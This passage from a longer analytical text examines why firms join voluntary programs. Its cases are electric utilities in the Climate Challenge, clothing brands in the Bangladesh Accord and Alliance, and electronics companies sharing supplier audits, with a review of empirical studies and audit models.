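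A more likely explanation is that the utilities most inclined to join early were already cleaner. The study compares emissions levels after the program began, not how much each utility's emissions changed. Its method also works only if the characteristics that predict joining don't affect emissions except through joining, and some of them probably do. Efficient utilities were more likely to join early. Delmas and Montes-Sancho say that efficiency affects environmental performance, but they did not adjust for it in the second stage. Pressure from a state's politicians could also lead a utility to burn less coal whether or not it joined the program.

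The estimates for early joiners, late joiners and all participants also fit together poorly. Early joiners made up three quarters of the participants, so averaging the early and late estimates by number of firms gives about −0.31, far from the −0.055 reported for all participants. The margins of error are wide enough to allow for both figures. For late joiners, they allow for anything from a reduction of about 0.24 tons to an increase of about 0.63. This range is too wide to conclude that late joiners made no reductions, although the data don't suggest that they made large ones.

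Welch, Mazur and Bretschneider (2000), in *Voluntary behavior by electric utilities*, evaluated the program's first years and found that participants did not cut their emissions significantly more than other utilities. According to Heo and colleagues, they also found that utilities with larger pledges increased their emissions more than non-participants did. The study covered only about 40 to 50 large utilities east of the Rocky Mountains and ended in 1997, perhaps before new equipment could make a difference. Delmas and Montes-Sancho treat it as a limited first look at the program. But nearly all the utilities that had joined by then had joined early, so the finding of no significant effect applies mostly to early joiners.

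Heo and colleagues used a method better suited to measuring change. They followed 358 power plants from 1990 to 2006, 225 of which belonged to participating utilities, and compared each plant with itself before, during and after the program. This controls for lasting differences between plants, including how clean they were at the start. While the program was running, participating plants emitted about 2 percent less carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour than expected, but the difference was not statistically significant. From 2001 to 2006 the difference was about 3 percent and statistically significant. The plants had begun switching to cleaner fuels during the program, and Heo and colleagues suggest that the results took time to show. They acknowledge that growing public concern about global warming could also explain the later improvement.

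Heo and colleagues also conclude that participation raised plants' total emissions. Their estimates don't really support this, because the effect depends on a plant's output and is about zero for a participating plant of average output.

Mandatory rules had a larger effect than the program. Plants subject to federal limits on nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and acid rain, emitted nearly 4 percent less carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, probably because they switched from coal and oil to natural gas. Aldy, Toffel and colleagues (2026) emphasize in *Voluntary Corporate Emission Targets in a Patchwork Policy Landscape* that such side effects remain difficult to separate from voluntary action. Lyon and Maxwell (2007) point out in *Public Voluntary Programs Reconsidered* that if members learn cheaper ways to cut pollution and other firms copy them, comparing the two groups will miss the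 benefit. That could hide a modest success, but not the return to 1990 levels that Clinton had promised, because the industry's emissions rose 20 percent.

### What the timing says about motives

The evidence on which utilities joined early is better than the evidence on emissions. Early joiners came from states with greener politicians, had more business before regulators, belonged to the trade association and were more visible. Delmas and Montes-Sancho conclude that they were under more pressure than later joiners. This contradicts the usual claim that early adopters have a problem to solve and late adopters give in to pressure.

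However, the pattern is much like the one in Tolbert and Zucker's study of civil service reform. Tolbert and Zucker interpreted the characteristics that predicted early adoption as signs of a city's own needs, while Delmas and Montes-Sancho interpret the ones in their study as signs of outside pressure. They disagree largely about what the measures indicate, and most of the utilities' measures could indicate either internal needs or outside pressure.

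Political pressure is consistent with both explanations. A utility in a state with green politicians may have wanted their approval, or it may have expected them to pass a law that would cost it money. Regulatory expenses are also ambiguous, because a utility asking a commission for higher rates can profit from the commissioners' goodwill. Trade association members heard about the program from their peers, but they also heard about it sooner and had probably joined the association because they agreed with its policies.

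The political measure also gives inconsistent results. Heo and colleagues used the same voting scores and found that plants in states with greener politicians were less likely to be in the program. They suggest that such plants had already spent their resources on complying with mandatory rules. But they also found that plants subject to nitrogen oxide limits were more likely to take part, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. Their analysis did not separate early from late joiners or adjust for trade association membership, and it counted a utility once for every plant it owned. These choices may explain part of the conflict between the two studies. In both, the raw relationship between voting scores and membership was weak, so the result depends heavily on which other factors the researchers adjusted for.

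Delmas and Montes-Sancho found that membership in the Sierra Club, a large environmental group, did not affect whether utilities joined. They suggest that the program was meant to head off regulation rather than to please environmentalists. But Maxwell and his co-authors had used membership in such groups to measure the threat of regulation, so this result doesn't help distinguish legitimacy pressure from cost-benefit calculation either.

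If early joiners were trying to pre-empt regulation, they were calculating as well as responding to pressure. The 49 non-joiners would also benefit from avoiding a law, so the larger utilities should have been the most willing to contribute. Utilities with more subsidiaries were indeed more likely to join, both early and late, but large firms also attract more pressure.

Some utilities also stood to gain individually from joining, because they might get credit for emissions cuts they had already made. If a future law required every utility to cut emissions by 10 percent from a base year, a utility that had already made its cheapest cuts would have to make expensive ones, while a competitor that had waited could still make the cheap ones. A utility that put its cuts on record early might get the government to count them. Delmas and Montes-Sancho argue that the prospect of credit attracted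 utilities that had already invested in cleaner operations, and they point to the early joiners' higher spending on pollution controls.

That spending is a poor measure of cuts in carbon dioxide, however, because it includes scrubbers, which remove sulfur, and even tall smokestacks. The government's emissions registry was also open to companies in any industry, so a utility could probably have recorded its cuts without joining. The credits were also uncertain. According to *CEI Comments on DOE Proposal to Rescind Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting Regulations* (Lewis, 2025), which supports abolishing the rules, the department did not complete regulations designed to make such credits possible until 2006, and it has since proposed to rescind them.

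A later threat of regulation allows a cleaner test of whether such threats prompt voluntary action. The Regulatory Review's *Credible and Stable Regulation Encourages Voluntary Climate Action* (2018) compares American companies with foreign ones in 2014 and 2015, when the United States was preparing the Clean Power Plan to limit power plants' carbon emissions. American companies increased their voluntary reporting of emissions more sharply than foreign companies, which did not face the same threat. But reporting emissions costs much less than cutting them, and a company might have started reporting only because it expected a law to require it soon.

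Late joiners of Climate Challenge had different reasons to sign than early joiners. Nine months after the ceremony, the nonprofit Council on Economic Priorities named Virginia Power among the country's worst polluters, partly because it had not joined. Other non-joiners could see that they might be named next. The standard measures would not capture this pressure, because it came from the growing list of members rather than from a state's politicians or regulators. It would have been strongest for utilities with poor records, and the late joiners had spent less on pollution controls than even the non-joiners.

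By October 1996, the Energy Department was saying that members' pledges would deliver almost half of the emission cuts the United States had promised internationally. A utility that joined after that could reasonably think the program would succeed without its help. In an earlier version of their paper, Delmas and Montes-Sancho described late joiners that took part only symbolically as free riders, because they shared the credit for other members' efforts. Such a utility gained approval at almost no cost, which fits both the legitimacy and the cost-benefit explanations.

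The early joiners had little reason to object. Delmas and Montes-Sancho suggest, following Lenox's work on the chemical industry, that these utilities preferred a large program with some idle members to a smaller one in which every member did the work. If well-known utilities had quit in protest, they would have drawn attention to the program's weakness and given Congress a reason to replace it with a law.

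## Clothing brands and the Bangladesh factory-safety agreements

In 2013 a building that housed several clothing factories collapsed in Bangladesh, and Western clothing companies responded with two rival safety collaborations, the Accord and the Alliance. Members of both paid for inspections, but only the Accord let unions enforce members' obligations through binding arbitration. More than 1,000 other importers joined neither. Researchers can therefore study both which firms joined a collaboration and which were willing to be legally bound by one.

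### The agreement that almost nobody signed

Rana Plaza was an eight-story office building near Dhaka, the capital. Garment factories on its upper floors supplied brands such as Benetton and Primark. Workers had told managers they were worried about the building, but the factories' owners insisted that they go in on the morning of April 24, 2013. The building collapsed that day, killing 1,129 people and injuring about 2,500, according to Ahlquist and Mosley's *Firm participation in voluntary regulatory initiatives* (2021). The collapse was the worst disaster in the garment industry's history.

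Labor groups had been warning of such an accident for years. *The History behind the Bangladesh Fire and Safety Accord* (2013), by Clean Clothes Campaign and Maquila Solidarity Network, which both helped negotiate the Accord, begins with a fire in February 2010 that killed 21 workers at the Garib & Garib factory. Some buyers later said they had noticed safety risks there before the fire and stopped placing orders. But they had not told other buyers or the authorities, and the factory stayed open.

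After another fire killed 29 workers that December, unions and labor groups drafted an agreement for independent inspections with public results. It would take effect only when four major buyers had signed. PVH, the American owner of Tommy Hilfiger and Calvin Klein, signed in March 2012, and the German retailer Tchibo signed in September. Gap had spent much of 2011 negotiating and had contributed to the text, but in October 2012 it announced its own program instead.

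PVH and Gap were both American companies with well-known brands, and both had bought from the factory that burned in December 2010. An explanation based only on a firm's nationality, visibility or connection to an accident would predict the same decision from both.

In November 2012 a fire at the Tazreen Fashion factory killed more than 110 people. Auditors had visited it a few weeks earlier. PVH, Tchibo and the labor groups urged other companies to sign the agreement, but none did. Walmart, Tesco, Carrefour and Migros suggested a separate, industry-led plan that had no binding way to settle disputes.

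Rana Plaza collapsed five months later. On May 5 the unions issued a revised agreement, now called the Accord, and gave companies until May 15 to endorse it. H&M, the largest buyer of clothing from Bangladesh, announced on May 13 that it would sign. Almost 40 companies followed within hours or days, and 67 had signed by early July. By July 2015, 220 companies had signed, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*, the program's own history.

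The terms had changed too little to explain this. Companies no longer had to try to move orders from a factory they dropped to another in Bangladesh, and they had more ways to help suppliers pay for repairs, but the commitment had grown from two years to five. The main changes were in the attention on the companies and their estimate of how likely another disaster was. The Tazreen fire should have increased both too, but it led no companies to join.

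The program needed four signatories to take effect, which may explain part of the delay. A third company signing in 2012 would have accepted obligations without bringing the program into effect. H&M's announcement made it nearly certain that the program would go ahead. Other companies may also have copied H&M, but the deadline was two days away, so many would have announced that week anyway.

### Two agreements for the same factories

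The American companies Gap, Target, Walmart and VF Corporation joined the Alliance instead. J-PAL's *The Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety* reports that companies organized the Alliance through the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington research institute, in talks chaired by two former senators. Both collaborations were to last five years. The main differences between them are in the texts of the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) and the Alliance's *Members Agreement*.

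| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Unions can take a company to binding arbitration, and courts in its home country can enforce the result | Members give up all claims against one another, and outsiders gain no rights |
| Role of unions | They sign the agreement and have as many seats as companies on the committee that runs it | They are not parties to the agreement; workers elect representatives to factory committees |
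| Paying for repairs | Companies must make repairs affordable for their main suppliers, through prices, loans or other help | Members may offer loans but don't have to |
| Publication of inspections | The public gets each report within six weeks | Members see the reports; the public gets a monthly list of factories, problems and progress |
| Freedom to leave suppliers | Companies must keep up orders from their main suppliers for two years, if this is commercially viable | Each member decides how to deal with a dangerous factory |

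The Alliance later began publishing its inspection reports, according to Ahlquist and Mosley. Under both agreements, the public could see which factories were dangerous but not which companies bought from them.

J-PAL describes the Alliance as legally binding too. Members were legally bound to pay dues, but nobody outside the Alliance could force them to do anything about a factory. A member that resigned in its first two years owed the rest of five years' dues, and one that resigned later owed an extra year's, unless it had stopped buying clothes from Bangladesh. Few members would have wanted to leave on those terms, so staying until 2018 is weak evidence of a company's commitment.

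In 2016 the Accord's unions used their power to bring two global brands to arbitration in The Hague for failing to deal with hazards that inspectors had found. Both brands settled, and one agreed to pay $2 million for repairs and $300,000 to a worker support fund.

The Alliance charged American companies importing more than $250 million of clothing a year from Bangladesh $1 million annually, while the Accord charged no company more than $500,000. The largest importers were therefore willing to pay twice as much for the agreement that unions couldn't enforce. Even the higher dues came to less than 0.4 percent of what such a company spent on Bangladeshi clothing. If these companies were calculating, they were probably trying to avoid lawsuits, repairs and the loss of freedom to switch suppliers.

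Gap's decisions suggest the same. It turned down a binding agreement in 2012 and again in 2013, but after Rana Plaza it joined a collaboration, which it had not needed the year before. The disaster made Gap more willing to work with its competitors, but apparently not to let unions enforce its commitments.

### About 50 joiners among 1,356 importers

Ahlquist and Mosley wanted to know which firms could have joined, as well as which did. They bought bills of lading, documents that name the recipient of each shipment arriving in the United States, and searched them for clothing from Bangladesh. The records covered parts of 2011 and 2012 and the period from March 2013 to August 2015.

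This gave them 1,356 importers. They could connect 24 to a company that had signed the Accord and 29 to a member of the Alliance. Fruit of the Loom belonged to both, so 52 importers, just under 4 percent, had joined at least one of the two. About 1,300 eligible importers had joined neither.

Ahlquist and Mosley then looked up each importer's business, ownership and headquarters. They classed brands and retailers as "consumer-facing", separating them from wholesalers, logistics firms and others that shoppers rarely hear of. They used a statistical model to estimate how each characteristic affected the chance of joining when the others, including the weight of clothing imported, stayed the same. Raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of a coefficient from the model gives an odds ratio. The coefficient for consumer-facing firms was 1.85, so their odds of joining were *e*^1.85, or about 6.4,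 times those of other importers.

| Characteristic | Odds of joining either | Odds of joining the Accord | Odds of joining the Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer-facing | 6.4 times | 9.0 times | 3.2 times |
| Publicly traded | 6.8 times | 2.9 times | 13.7 times |
| Headquarters in the United States | 0.36 times | 0.14 times | 1.6 times (not significant) |

By these estimates, if a privately owned wholesaler had a 1 percent chance of joining either agreement, a publicly traded brand from the same country that imported the same amount would have about a 30 percent chance. The estimates are rough because so few firms joined. The true multiplier for consumer-facing firms could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 13, and the range for publicly traded firms is almost the same.

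Large importers were also more likely to join. An importer at the 75th percentile by import weight was about twice as likely to sign the Accord as one at the 25th, and more than three times as likely to join the Alliance. Olson's argument predicts this, since a company that buys a lot of clothing from Bangladesh bears more of the damage when people associate the country with deadly factories.

American firms' odds of signing the legally binding Accord were 86 percent lower than those of other importers. The estimate for the Alliance was too uncertain to show whether American firms were more or less likely to join, so the results don't clearly show that they avoided safety collaborations in general. Two American firms did sign related agreements. PVH was the first company to sign the Accord's predecessor, and American Eagle appears in the International Accord's *List of Accord brand signatories*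 (2023).

### What the customs records miss

The records cover only firms that import into the United States. Most Accord signatories were European, and only 22 of the roughly 230 that Ahlquist and Mosley list appear in the records. The foreign companies that do appear tend to be large multinationals, while the American ones include many small importers. Adjusting for the amount imported reduces this problem but may not remove it.

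Importers can also disguise their names to keep competitors from studying their shipments. Ahlquist and Mosley estimate that their data cover 40 to 50 percent of the value of American clothing imports from Bangladesh. Between April 2013 and August 2015, an average of 82 percent of the volume in the data went to importers they could not connect to either agreement. They treat the signatories' share as a minimum, because some of that 82 percent probably went to signatories under other names.

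It is also unclear how many of the 1,300 non-joiners had a real decision to make. A freight company that receives a container of shirts did not choose the factory and has no supplier to inspect. The Alliance was open to companies that sell or market clothing. It also gave non-member wholesalers access to its information if they paid the same contributions and accepted most of the same obligations as members. A wholesaler that did this would count as a non-joiner. Part of the difference between consumer-facing firms and the rest may therefore exist because the agreements were designed for brands and retailers.

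Some firms left Bangladesh. Disney decided not to produce there because of the risk to its reputation. Leaving may have been cheaper than joining an agreement for a company that buys little from the country. However, Ahlquist and Mosley found no general shift of American imports away from Bangladesh.

Staying in Bangladesh without joining was also attractive, because many factories there sew for several companies. Once one customer's collaboration has inspected a factory and made its owner install fire doors, the workers making other companies' clothes are safer too. A small importer could therefore get a safer supplier and a lower risk of scandal without paying dues. Ahlquist and Mosley suggest free riding as one reason so many firms stayed out, but the shipping records don't show how many of those firms used inspected factories.

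### Material interest or the expectations of others

Ahlquist and Mosley interpret their results as evidence that firms joined out of material interest. In their account, membership protects a company's name when there is an accident or a campaign against it, and only members get this benefit. If the agreements prevent accidents, they also provide a collective benefit by protecting every company that sells clothes made in Bangladesh. Firms with a brand to protect or shareholders who might sell should value the member-only benefit most, and those are the firms that joined.

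But Ahlquist and Mosley assumed the material motive without testing it. They did not measure what membership was worth to any company. An institutional researcher could attribute the same pattern to legitimacy pressure, as with visible firms in other industries.

Nationality seems more promising as a test, because American and European importers used the same Bangladeshi factories and sold to the same American shoppers. Ahlquist and Mosley attribute the difference in joining the Accord partly to corporate culture. European companies are more used to sharing decisions with organized labor, and their customers, shareholders and governments expect them to. But American companies also said that the Accord exposed them to too much legal liability. If they were right about the risk, the agreement would have cost them more than it cost European companies, which could explain their refusal without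 any difference in culture.

Fransen and Burgoon (2014), in *Privatizing or socializing corporate responsibility*, studied how European clothing companies chose among competing labor programs. Ahlquist and Mosley cite the study for the idea that national business cultures and regulations shape these choices. The study's own summary puts more weight on campaign groups, consumers and the media, whose pressure made companies prefer programs that outsiders helped to run. Campaigners used informal contacts as well as public criticism. Both explanations could be true if campaigners are stronger in some countries than in others. Fransen and Burgoon also found no significant connection between a company's ownership and its participation, so the large effect of being publicly traded may be limited to firms that sell in America.

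The desire to pre-empt regulation was probably a weaker motive here than in the chemical industry or among electric utilities. Factory owners in Bangladesh had close ties to politicians, and Ahlquist and Mosley think the government was unlikely to regulate them strictly, so buyers had little reason to fear local laws. Companies may have worried more about laws at home. In 2017 France became the first country to require large firms to deal with human rights risks in their supply chains.

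### What companies said about signing

For *Changing Governance System for Labour*, Schüßler and Lohmeyer (2017) interviewed managers at 19 German companies, more than half of which joined the Accord. A few had helped develop its predecessor, others signed within months of the collapse, and some waited until the program had settled down. The managers' reasons for joining fit both explanations. They cited media attention to their business in Bangladesh and the fear that another factory might collapse.

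One manager was astonished at how quickly the company's leaders decided to join the Accord, before it was fully set up. Nobody could have calculated the exact cost at that point. The first signatories agreed to pay dues knowing only the maximum, because the formula did not exist yet, and nobody knew how much repair work the inspectors would order. A company may still have judged that almost any likely bill would be smaller than the damage from another Rana Plaza. But the speed suggests that these decisions did not result from a careful comparison of costs and benefits.

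Schüßler and Lohmeyer describe most German companies as followers that signed more or less reluctantly. Often a large retailer that sold their clothes had pressed them to join. The pressure was coercive, but joining was also a straightforward calculation for the clothing company, which could lose an important customer if it refused.

Shoppers seem to have put little direct pressure on these companies. Only one of the 19 reported consumer pressure after Rana Plaza, and it left Bangladesh almost entirely instead of joining the Accord. If this was typical, consumer-facing firms joined because of pressure from journalists, campaigners and business customers, or because they feared what shoppers might do later.

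Some companies joined although they bought little from Bangladesh. Schüßler and Lohmeyer note that these firms strongly emphasize social responsibility in general. They had less to gain from safer Bangladeshi factories than the big importers, so their decision fits conviction or legitimacy pressure better than a narrow cost-benefit calculation. But calculation may still explain it, because a small share of a very large company's purchases can be a lot of clothing, and a company known for its responsibility has more to lose from a scandal.

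Schuessler, Frenkel and Wright (2019), in *Changes in the governance of labor standards*, compared 20 companies in Australia and Germany. Those that started with low labor standards changed their purchasing policies and signed the Accord. Those with medium or high standards responded in different ways, and some changed nothing. They attribute the variation to differences in the pressure companies faced in each country. Companies with low standards probably had the most to change, which should have made joining expensive. They were also the most vulnerable to criticism, as the dirtier firms in Responsible Care may have been.

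In Australia, some of that pressure was public. When Kmart and Target became the first two Australian companies to sign, Oxfam Australia used the announcement to name Cotton On and Big W as companies that had not signed.

Collaborating can also make it cheaper for a company to do what it already thinks is right. A retailer that pays for repairs on its own may lose sales to a competitor that doesn't. Schüßler, Lohmeyer and Ashwin (2022), in *We Can't Compete on Human Rights*, use the term "market-protected spaces", which suggests areas that companies agree to keep out of competition. A manager who believes in safer factories therefore has a commercial reason to want competitors to join, so conviction and calculation can lead to the same decision.

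### Inspections and repairs

Participation in the Accord was largely substantive. By the end of its first term in 2018, its inspectors had visited more than 2,000 factories and found more than 150,000 hazards. Factories had fixed nearly 90 percent of the hazards found in the first round of inspections. The Alliance had carried out more than 900 inspections, some of them in factories that the Accord also covered, and 428 factories had completed the main repairs it required.

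These figures come from the two organizations themselves and don't show how many repairs would have happened without the organizations. But inspectors independent of the buyers wrote the Accord's public reports, which made symbolic participation harder than in Responsible Care, where members assessed themselves. The arbitration cases also show that some brands had to be pushed to keep their promises.

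Members had more room for symbolic participation in funding repairs. The Accord required companies to make repairs affordable for their main suppliers but did not set the amount they had to pay. A brand could meet the requirement through the prices it paid for clothes, which outsiders could not easily check. Some factory owners complained that members never provided enough.

### Who signed again

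The Accord's term ended in May 2018, which allowed companies to leave without breaking a promise. By January 2018, only about 60 had signed the agreement replacing it. A group of investors urged others to sign. In April, the Human Rights Law Centre's *Australian fashion's safety shame* criticized Australian brands, including Kmart, Target, Big W and the clothing group APG, for not signing. By March 2019, the new agreement had 192 signatories, nearly as many as the old one had at its peak.

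The Alliance closed at the end of 2018. In March 2019, several former members and some other brands started Nirapon, a locally managed organization, to continue part of the Alliance's monitoring and training. So after five years, the companies that had refused to be legally bound were collaborating more loosely, while most Accord members accepted legal obligations again.

Renewal was slow again in 2021, when the agreement became the International Accord and prepared to expand beyond Bangladesh. *World's Biggest Brands Back International Accord for Worker Safety*, a trade press report, reported 77 signatories at the start, including H&M, Zara's owner Inditex and Uniqlo's owner Fast Retailing. More than 175 had signed within a year, according to the International Accord. Big W and APG, which campaigners had criticized in 2018, had both signed by April 2023. Brands that had not signed at the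 start of a term had therefore often delayed signing rather than left the agreement.

The agreement now has more signatories than ever. In September 2026 the International Accord (2026) announced that it had reached 300 signatories, based in 26 countries. Together they buy about $26 billion of goods a year from more than 2,000 factories in Bangladesh and Pakistan.

Membership grew as the public anger after Rana Plaza faded, so most companies probably didn't join only to get through it. Cost-benefit calculation could still have played a part. Factories had already made most of the urgent repairs, so membership may have become cheaper, and sharing inspections saves each company from paying for its own. Legitimacy pressure could also have kept companies in, because campaigners continued to name those that didn't sign. By the 2020s, people may have expected any responsible clothing company to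 belong.

Companies sometimes leave a collaboration when its requirements increase. After Rana Plaza, the German government started the Textile Partnership, a body in which companies, unions and campaigners agree on social and environmental goals. It had about 190 members in late 2016. Schüßler and Lohmeyer report that about 40 left within months when members had to commit to a road map. The Accord may have avoided such a loss because it was demanding from the beginning, so companies that disliked binding commitments never joined.

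More recently, some companies have refused to join the safety program in Pakistan. Companies that sign the International Accord (2023) must consider joining the program in each country where they buy, but they don't have to join them all. The Pakistan program was renewed from January 2026, and more than 100 companies signed again. IndustriALL, one of the union federations behind the agreement, reports in *Brands and trade unions renew Pakistan Accord* that four brands that buy from Pakistan, including Hugo Boss and the Polish company LPP, did not intend to sign, which it called "completely unacceptable". Ahlquist and Mosley's results would suggest that a well-known, publicly traded European company like Hugo Boss would join.

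The total number of signatories also doesn't show which companies left and which replaced them. To learn why companies stay, researchers would have to follow each one through the renewals of 2018, 2021 and 2023 and compare its decisions with changes in its dues, its purchases and the campaigns against it. Later years will be less useful for this because the current agreement renews automatically for another three years after its first three, so a company can remain a member without making a new decision.

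## Electronics brands and shared supplier audits

Electronics factories, like the clothing factories in Bangladesh, often supply several competing brands. If each brand sends its own inspectors, the brands pay for the same inspection several times. Sharing one inspection, usually called an audit, saves them money, a more concrete gain than a better reputation. But a company saves on audits only if it would otherwise have paid for them, and computer companies had only just begun to monitor their suppliers when they agreed on a common code in 2004.

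### A critical report and a common code

In January 2004 the Catholic aid agency CAFOD published *Clean Up Your Computer*, a report by Astill and Griffith on the factories that supply computer companies. It drew on interviews with workers in Mexico, Thailand and China. In Dongguan, China, some workers earned a basic wage of $37 a month and could reach the legal minimum of $54 only through excessive overtime. In the peak season they might work 15 or 16 hours a day, seven days a week. The report criticized the three leading brands, Dell, Hewlett-Packard (HP) and IBM, and observed that computer companies, unlike clothing companies, had so far escaped scrutiny over labor.

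Dell adopted a new code of conduct for its suppliers within weeks, according to Ekklesia's *Dell improves labour code after agency campaign* (2004). In October, Dell, HP and IBM released a common code. According to HP's *Electronic Industry Code of Conduct* (2009), they had been drafting it since June with contract manufacturers, which build products that other companies sell. InternetNews' *Computer Makers Sign Joint Code of Conduct* lists five: Celestica, Flextronics, Jabil, Sanmina-SCI and Solectron.

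Vatican Radio's *CAFOD Calls for Fair Labour Practices in Electronics Industry* (2008) credits CAFOD's campaign with persuading Dell and IBM to sign up to codes. The timing supports this, at least for Dell. But CAFOD had asked companies to adopt codes based on international labor standards, which each company could do alone, and Dell had already responded with its own code. According to eWEEK's *HP, Dell and IBM Team Up on Social Responsibility*, all three brands had separate codes and enforcement procedures before they adopted a common code, and HP had carried out at least 100 audits in the previous year. Criticism gave the brands a reason to have a code, but it doesn't explain why they wanted to share one with their competitors.

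The founders gave practical reasons. Stan Litow of IBM told eWEEK that a common code would make all the companies more efficient. Mike Fawkes of HP cited "the strength of the signal", meaning that suppliers would listen if three major customers used the same criteria. Executives who only wanted credit for good intentions would probably not have emphasized efficiency.

Cisco, Intel and Microsoft quickly endorsed the code. Lippman (2005), in *Can Building a Computer Be "No Sweat"?*, reported that his investment firm, Trillium Asset Management, was urging Altera, Analog Devices and Semtech to adopt it too. Few shoppers could name the chips these last three companies make, so a shareholder may have put more pressure on them than consumers did.

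### What members pay and promise

The group that grew out of the code has been called the Responsible Business Alliance (RBA) since 2017, and it now also admits car, toy and retail companies. Members pay annual dues of $25,000 to $55,000, depending on revenue, and a one-time application fee of $5,000. The RBA has four membership levels, each adding to the duties of the one before.

| Level | Main duties |
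|---|---|
| Supporter | Endorse the RBA's mission |
| Affiliate | Commit publicly to the code and complete a questionnaire about the company |
| Regular | Audit high-risk factories, accept other members' audits and get the most serious violations corrected |
| Full | Prove to the RBA's staff that the company meets these duties, and publish data on its conduct |

The Responsible Business Alliance's *Membership Compliance Program* (2021) requires Regular and Full members to audit all of their own high-risk factories and half of their high-risk major suppliers. If an audit finds child labor, forced labor, falsified records or an imminent danger to workers, the member has 90 days to get the problem corrected. A Regular or Full member that does not meet the requirements becomes an Affiliate and loses its vote and any seat on the board. In serious cases, the alliance can suspend or remove the member.

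Members don't have to move up a level, so a company can stay a Supporter indefinitely without auditing anything. The RBA's public list marks Regular members with an R and Full members with an F and leaves the rest unmarked. A customer who doesn't know about the letters could easily mistake a Supporter for a company that inspects its factories. The RBA's website once said that members "commit and are held accountable" to the code, but its *About the RBA* now says that they "are encouraged to commit" to it, which describes Supporters more accurately.

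### Ten audits or one

In the standard audit of the Responsible Business Alliance (RBA), an approved outside firm inspects the factory against the group's whole code of conduct, and a separate reviewer checks the findings. The factory, its customers or both pay for the audit. The factory owns the report and can give it to all its customers. Regular and Full members are expected to accept a report less than 18 months old instead of ordering another audit. A member with particular concerns can add its own questions to the shared audit, according to the RBA.

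As an illustration, suppose an audit costs $8,000 in fees and takes up staff time worth $4,000 at the factory. If ten customers audit the factory separately, they spend $80,000 and the factory spends $40,000. Its managers must also comply with ten customer codes, each of which may set a different limit on overtime. One shared audit reduces the total from $120,000 to $12,000. If the customers split the fee equally, each pays $800 and saves $7,200.

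A member that pays the lowest dues would then save more than it pays by sharing four such audits a year, and one that pays the highest dues would need to share eight. If only two customers share each factory, each customer saves $4,000, and the same members would need to share seven and 14 audits. Companies that already audit many suppliers used by other members therefore have the most to gain. Regular membership would add costs for a company that audits no suppliers, because it would have to start auditing them.

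Suppliers can get much of the saving from shared audits without joining. For $250 a year per factory, they can use the Responsible Business Alliance's online system to schedule an audit and share the report with several customers. A supplier with ten factories would pay $2,500, a tenth of the lowest membership dues. A brand that isn't a member could also ask its suppliers for reports they already have.

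### When cooperation makes buyers less careful

Sharing audits also affects how carefully buyers inspect factories and how well factories comply. *Improving Supplier Compliance Through Joint and Shared Audits with Collective Penalty* (Caro, Chintapalli and colleagues, 2018) models this with two identical buyers and one supplier. Each buyer chooses how thoroughly to audit, which determines its chance of detecting a violation. At the same time, the supplier chooses how much to spend on safety, which determines its chance of complying. Detection and compliance both become more expensive as they approach certainty.

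If a buyer detects a violation, it rejects the goods, and the supplier loses the sale and some goodwill. If the buyer misses it, the public may find out, and the expected damage to the buyer is greater than its profit on the goods. Caro and colleagues compared three arrangements. In the first, the buyers audit and punish the supplier separately. In the second, they audit separately but share the results, and a supplier that fails either audit loses both customers. In the third, they pay for a single joint audit, and a supplier that fails it loses both customers.

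Let *D* be the damage from an undetected violation minus the buyer's profit margin, and let *A* be the cost of a perfect audit. The supplier's return on compliance, *r*, is what it loses when one buyer catches it, divided by twice the cost of full compliance. With separate audits, the supplier's chance of complying is *rD*/(*A* + *rD*). With a joint audit it is 2*rD*/(*A* + 2*rD*), which is always higher. In this model, a joint audit therefore raises compliance as much as halving the cost of separate audits would, and buyers spend part of the saving on more thorough audits.

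Sharing results is less reliable. The table applies the model to two situations, using prices and damages from Caro and colleagues' numerical examples. In the first, a perfect audit costs 100 and full compliance costs 800. In the second, a perfect audit costs 5 and full compliance costs 1,500.

| | Separate audits | Shared results | Joint audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly audits, cheap compliance: each audit's chance of detecting a violation | 23% | 15% | 30% |
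| Costly audits, cheap compliance: supplier's chance of complying | 54% | 65% | 70% |
| Cheap audits, costly compliance: each audit's chance of detecting a violation | 73% | 47% | 76% |
| Cheap audits, costly compliance: supplier's chance of complying | 93% | 91% | 96% |

When buyers share audit results, each audits less because it can rely on the other. In the first situation, the collective penalty more than makes up for the reduced auditing. In the second it doesn't, and the supplier complies slightly less than it would with separate audits. Sharing reduces compliance only if *r* is below about 0.81 and *A* is less than *D* × (0.81 − *r*).

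Joint audits always raise the buyers' profits in the model, but they lower the supplier's, because it spends more on compliance. The buyers can afford to compensate it if, for example, a scandal would cost each of them more than full compliance costs the supplier. The model leaves out the time a factory spends on repeated audits, so real suppliers may benefit more from joint audits than the model predicts. It also assumes that both buyers drop a supplier that fails. The RBA requires members to get violations corrected but not to drop the supplier, and this weaker threat would reduce compliance.

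The two buyers in this model don't compete with each other, so the model is a poor fit for Dell and HP. Fang and Cho (2020), in *Cooperative Approaches to Managing Social Responsibility in a Market with Externalities*, studied many competing firms that share a supplier. In their model, a scandal at one firm can hurt or help the others. Some consumers can't tell which firms are responsible, so they stop buying from all of them, as in a reputation commons. Others know which firm is to blame and switch to its rivals.

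Firms have reason to cooperate when a rival's scandal hurts them more than it helps them. In the online appendix to Fang and Cho's paper, no group of firms wants to leave an industry-wide joint audit if rivals' violations harm a firm at least as much as they benefit it, or if audits are expensive enough. But cooperation can make violations more likely when that benefit is large relative to the harm. A firm that audits alone has an extra reason to be thorough, since it will win customers if its rivals get caught and it doesn't. That reason disappears when all the firms rely on the same audit, because none can be cleaner than the others. If the whole industry cooperates, having more firms makes joint audits more likely to reduce violations, but makes sharing separate audits less likely to reduce them.

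Fang and Cho assume that a firm always drops a supplier that fails an audit. *Supplier Audit Information Sharing and Responsible Sourcing* (Ha, Shang and Wang, 2023) models two competing firms that can either keep the failed supplier or pay more for a safe one. In this model, the firms share audit results when the safe supplier costs slightly more or much more, but not when the extra cost is moderate. Sharing makes their sourcing less responsible overall when the extra cost is low and more responsible when it is high.

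Competition can also discourage firms from separately auditing a supplier they share, even when auditing it would bring them the most profit as a group. *Supplier Centrality and Auditing Priority in Socially-Responsible Supply Chains*, by Chen, Qi and Dawande, presents a model of this problem in which a joint audit solves it.

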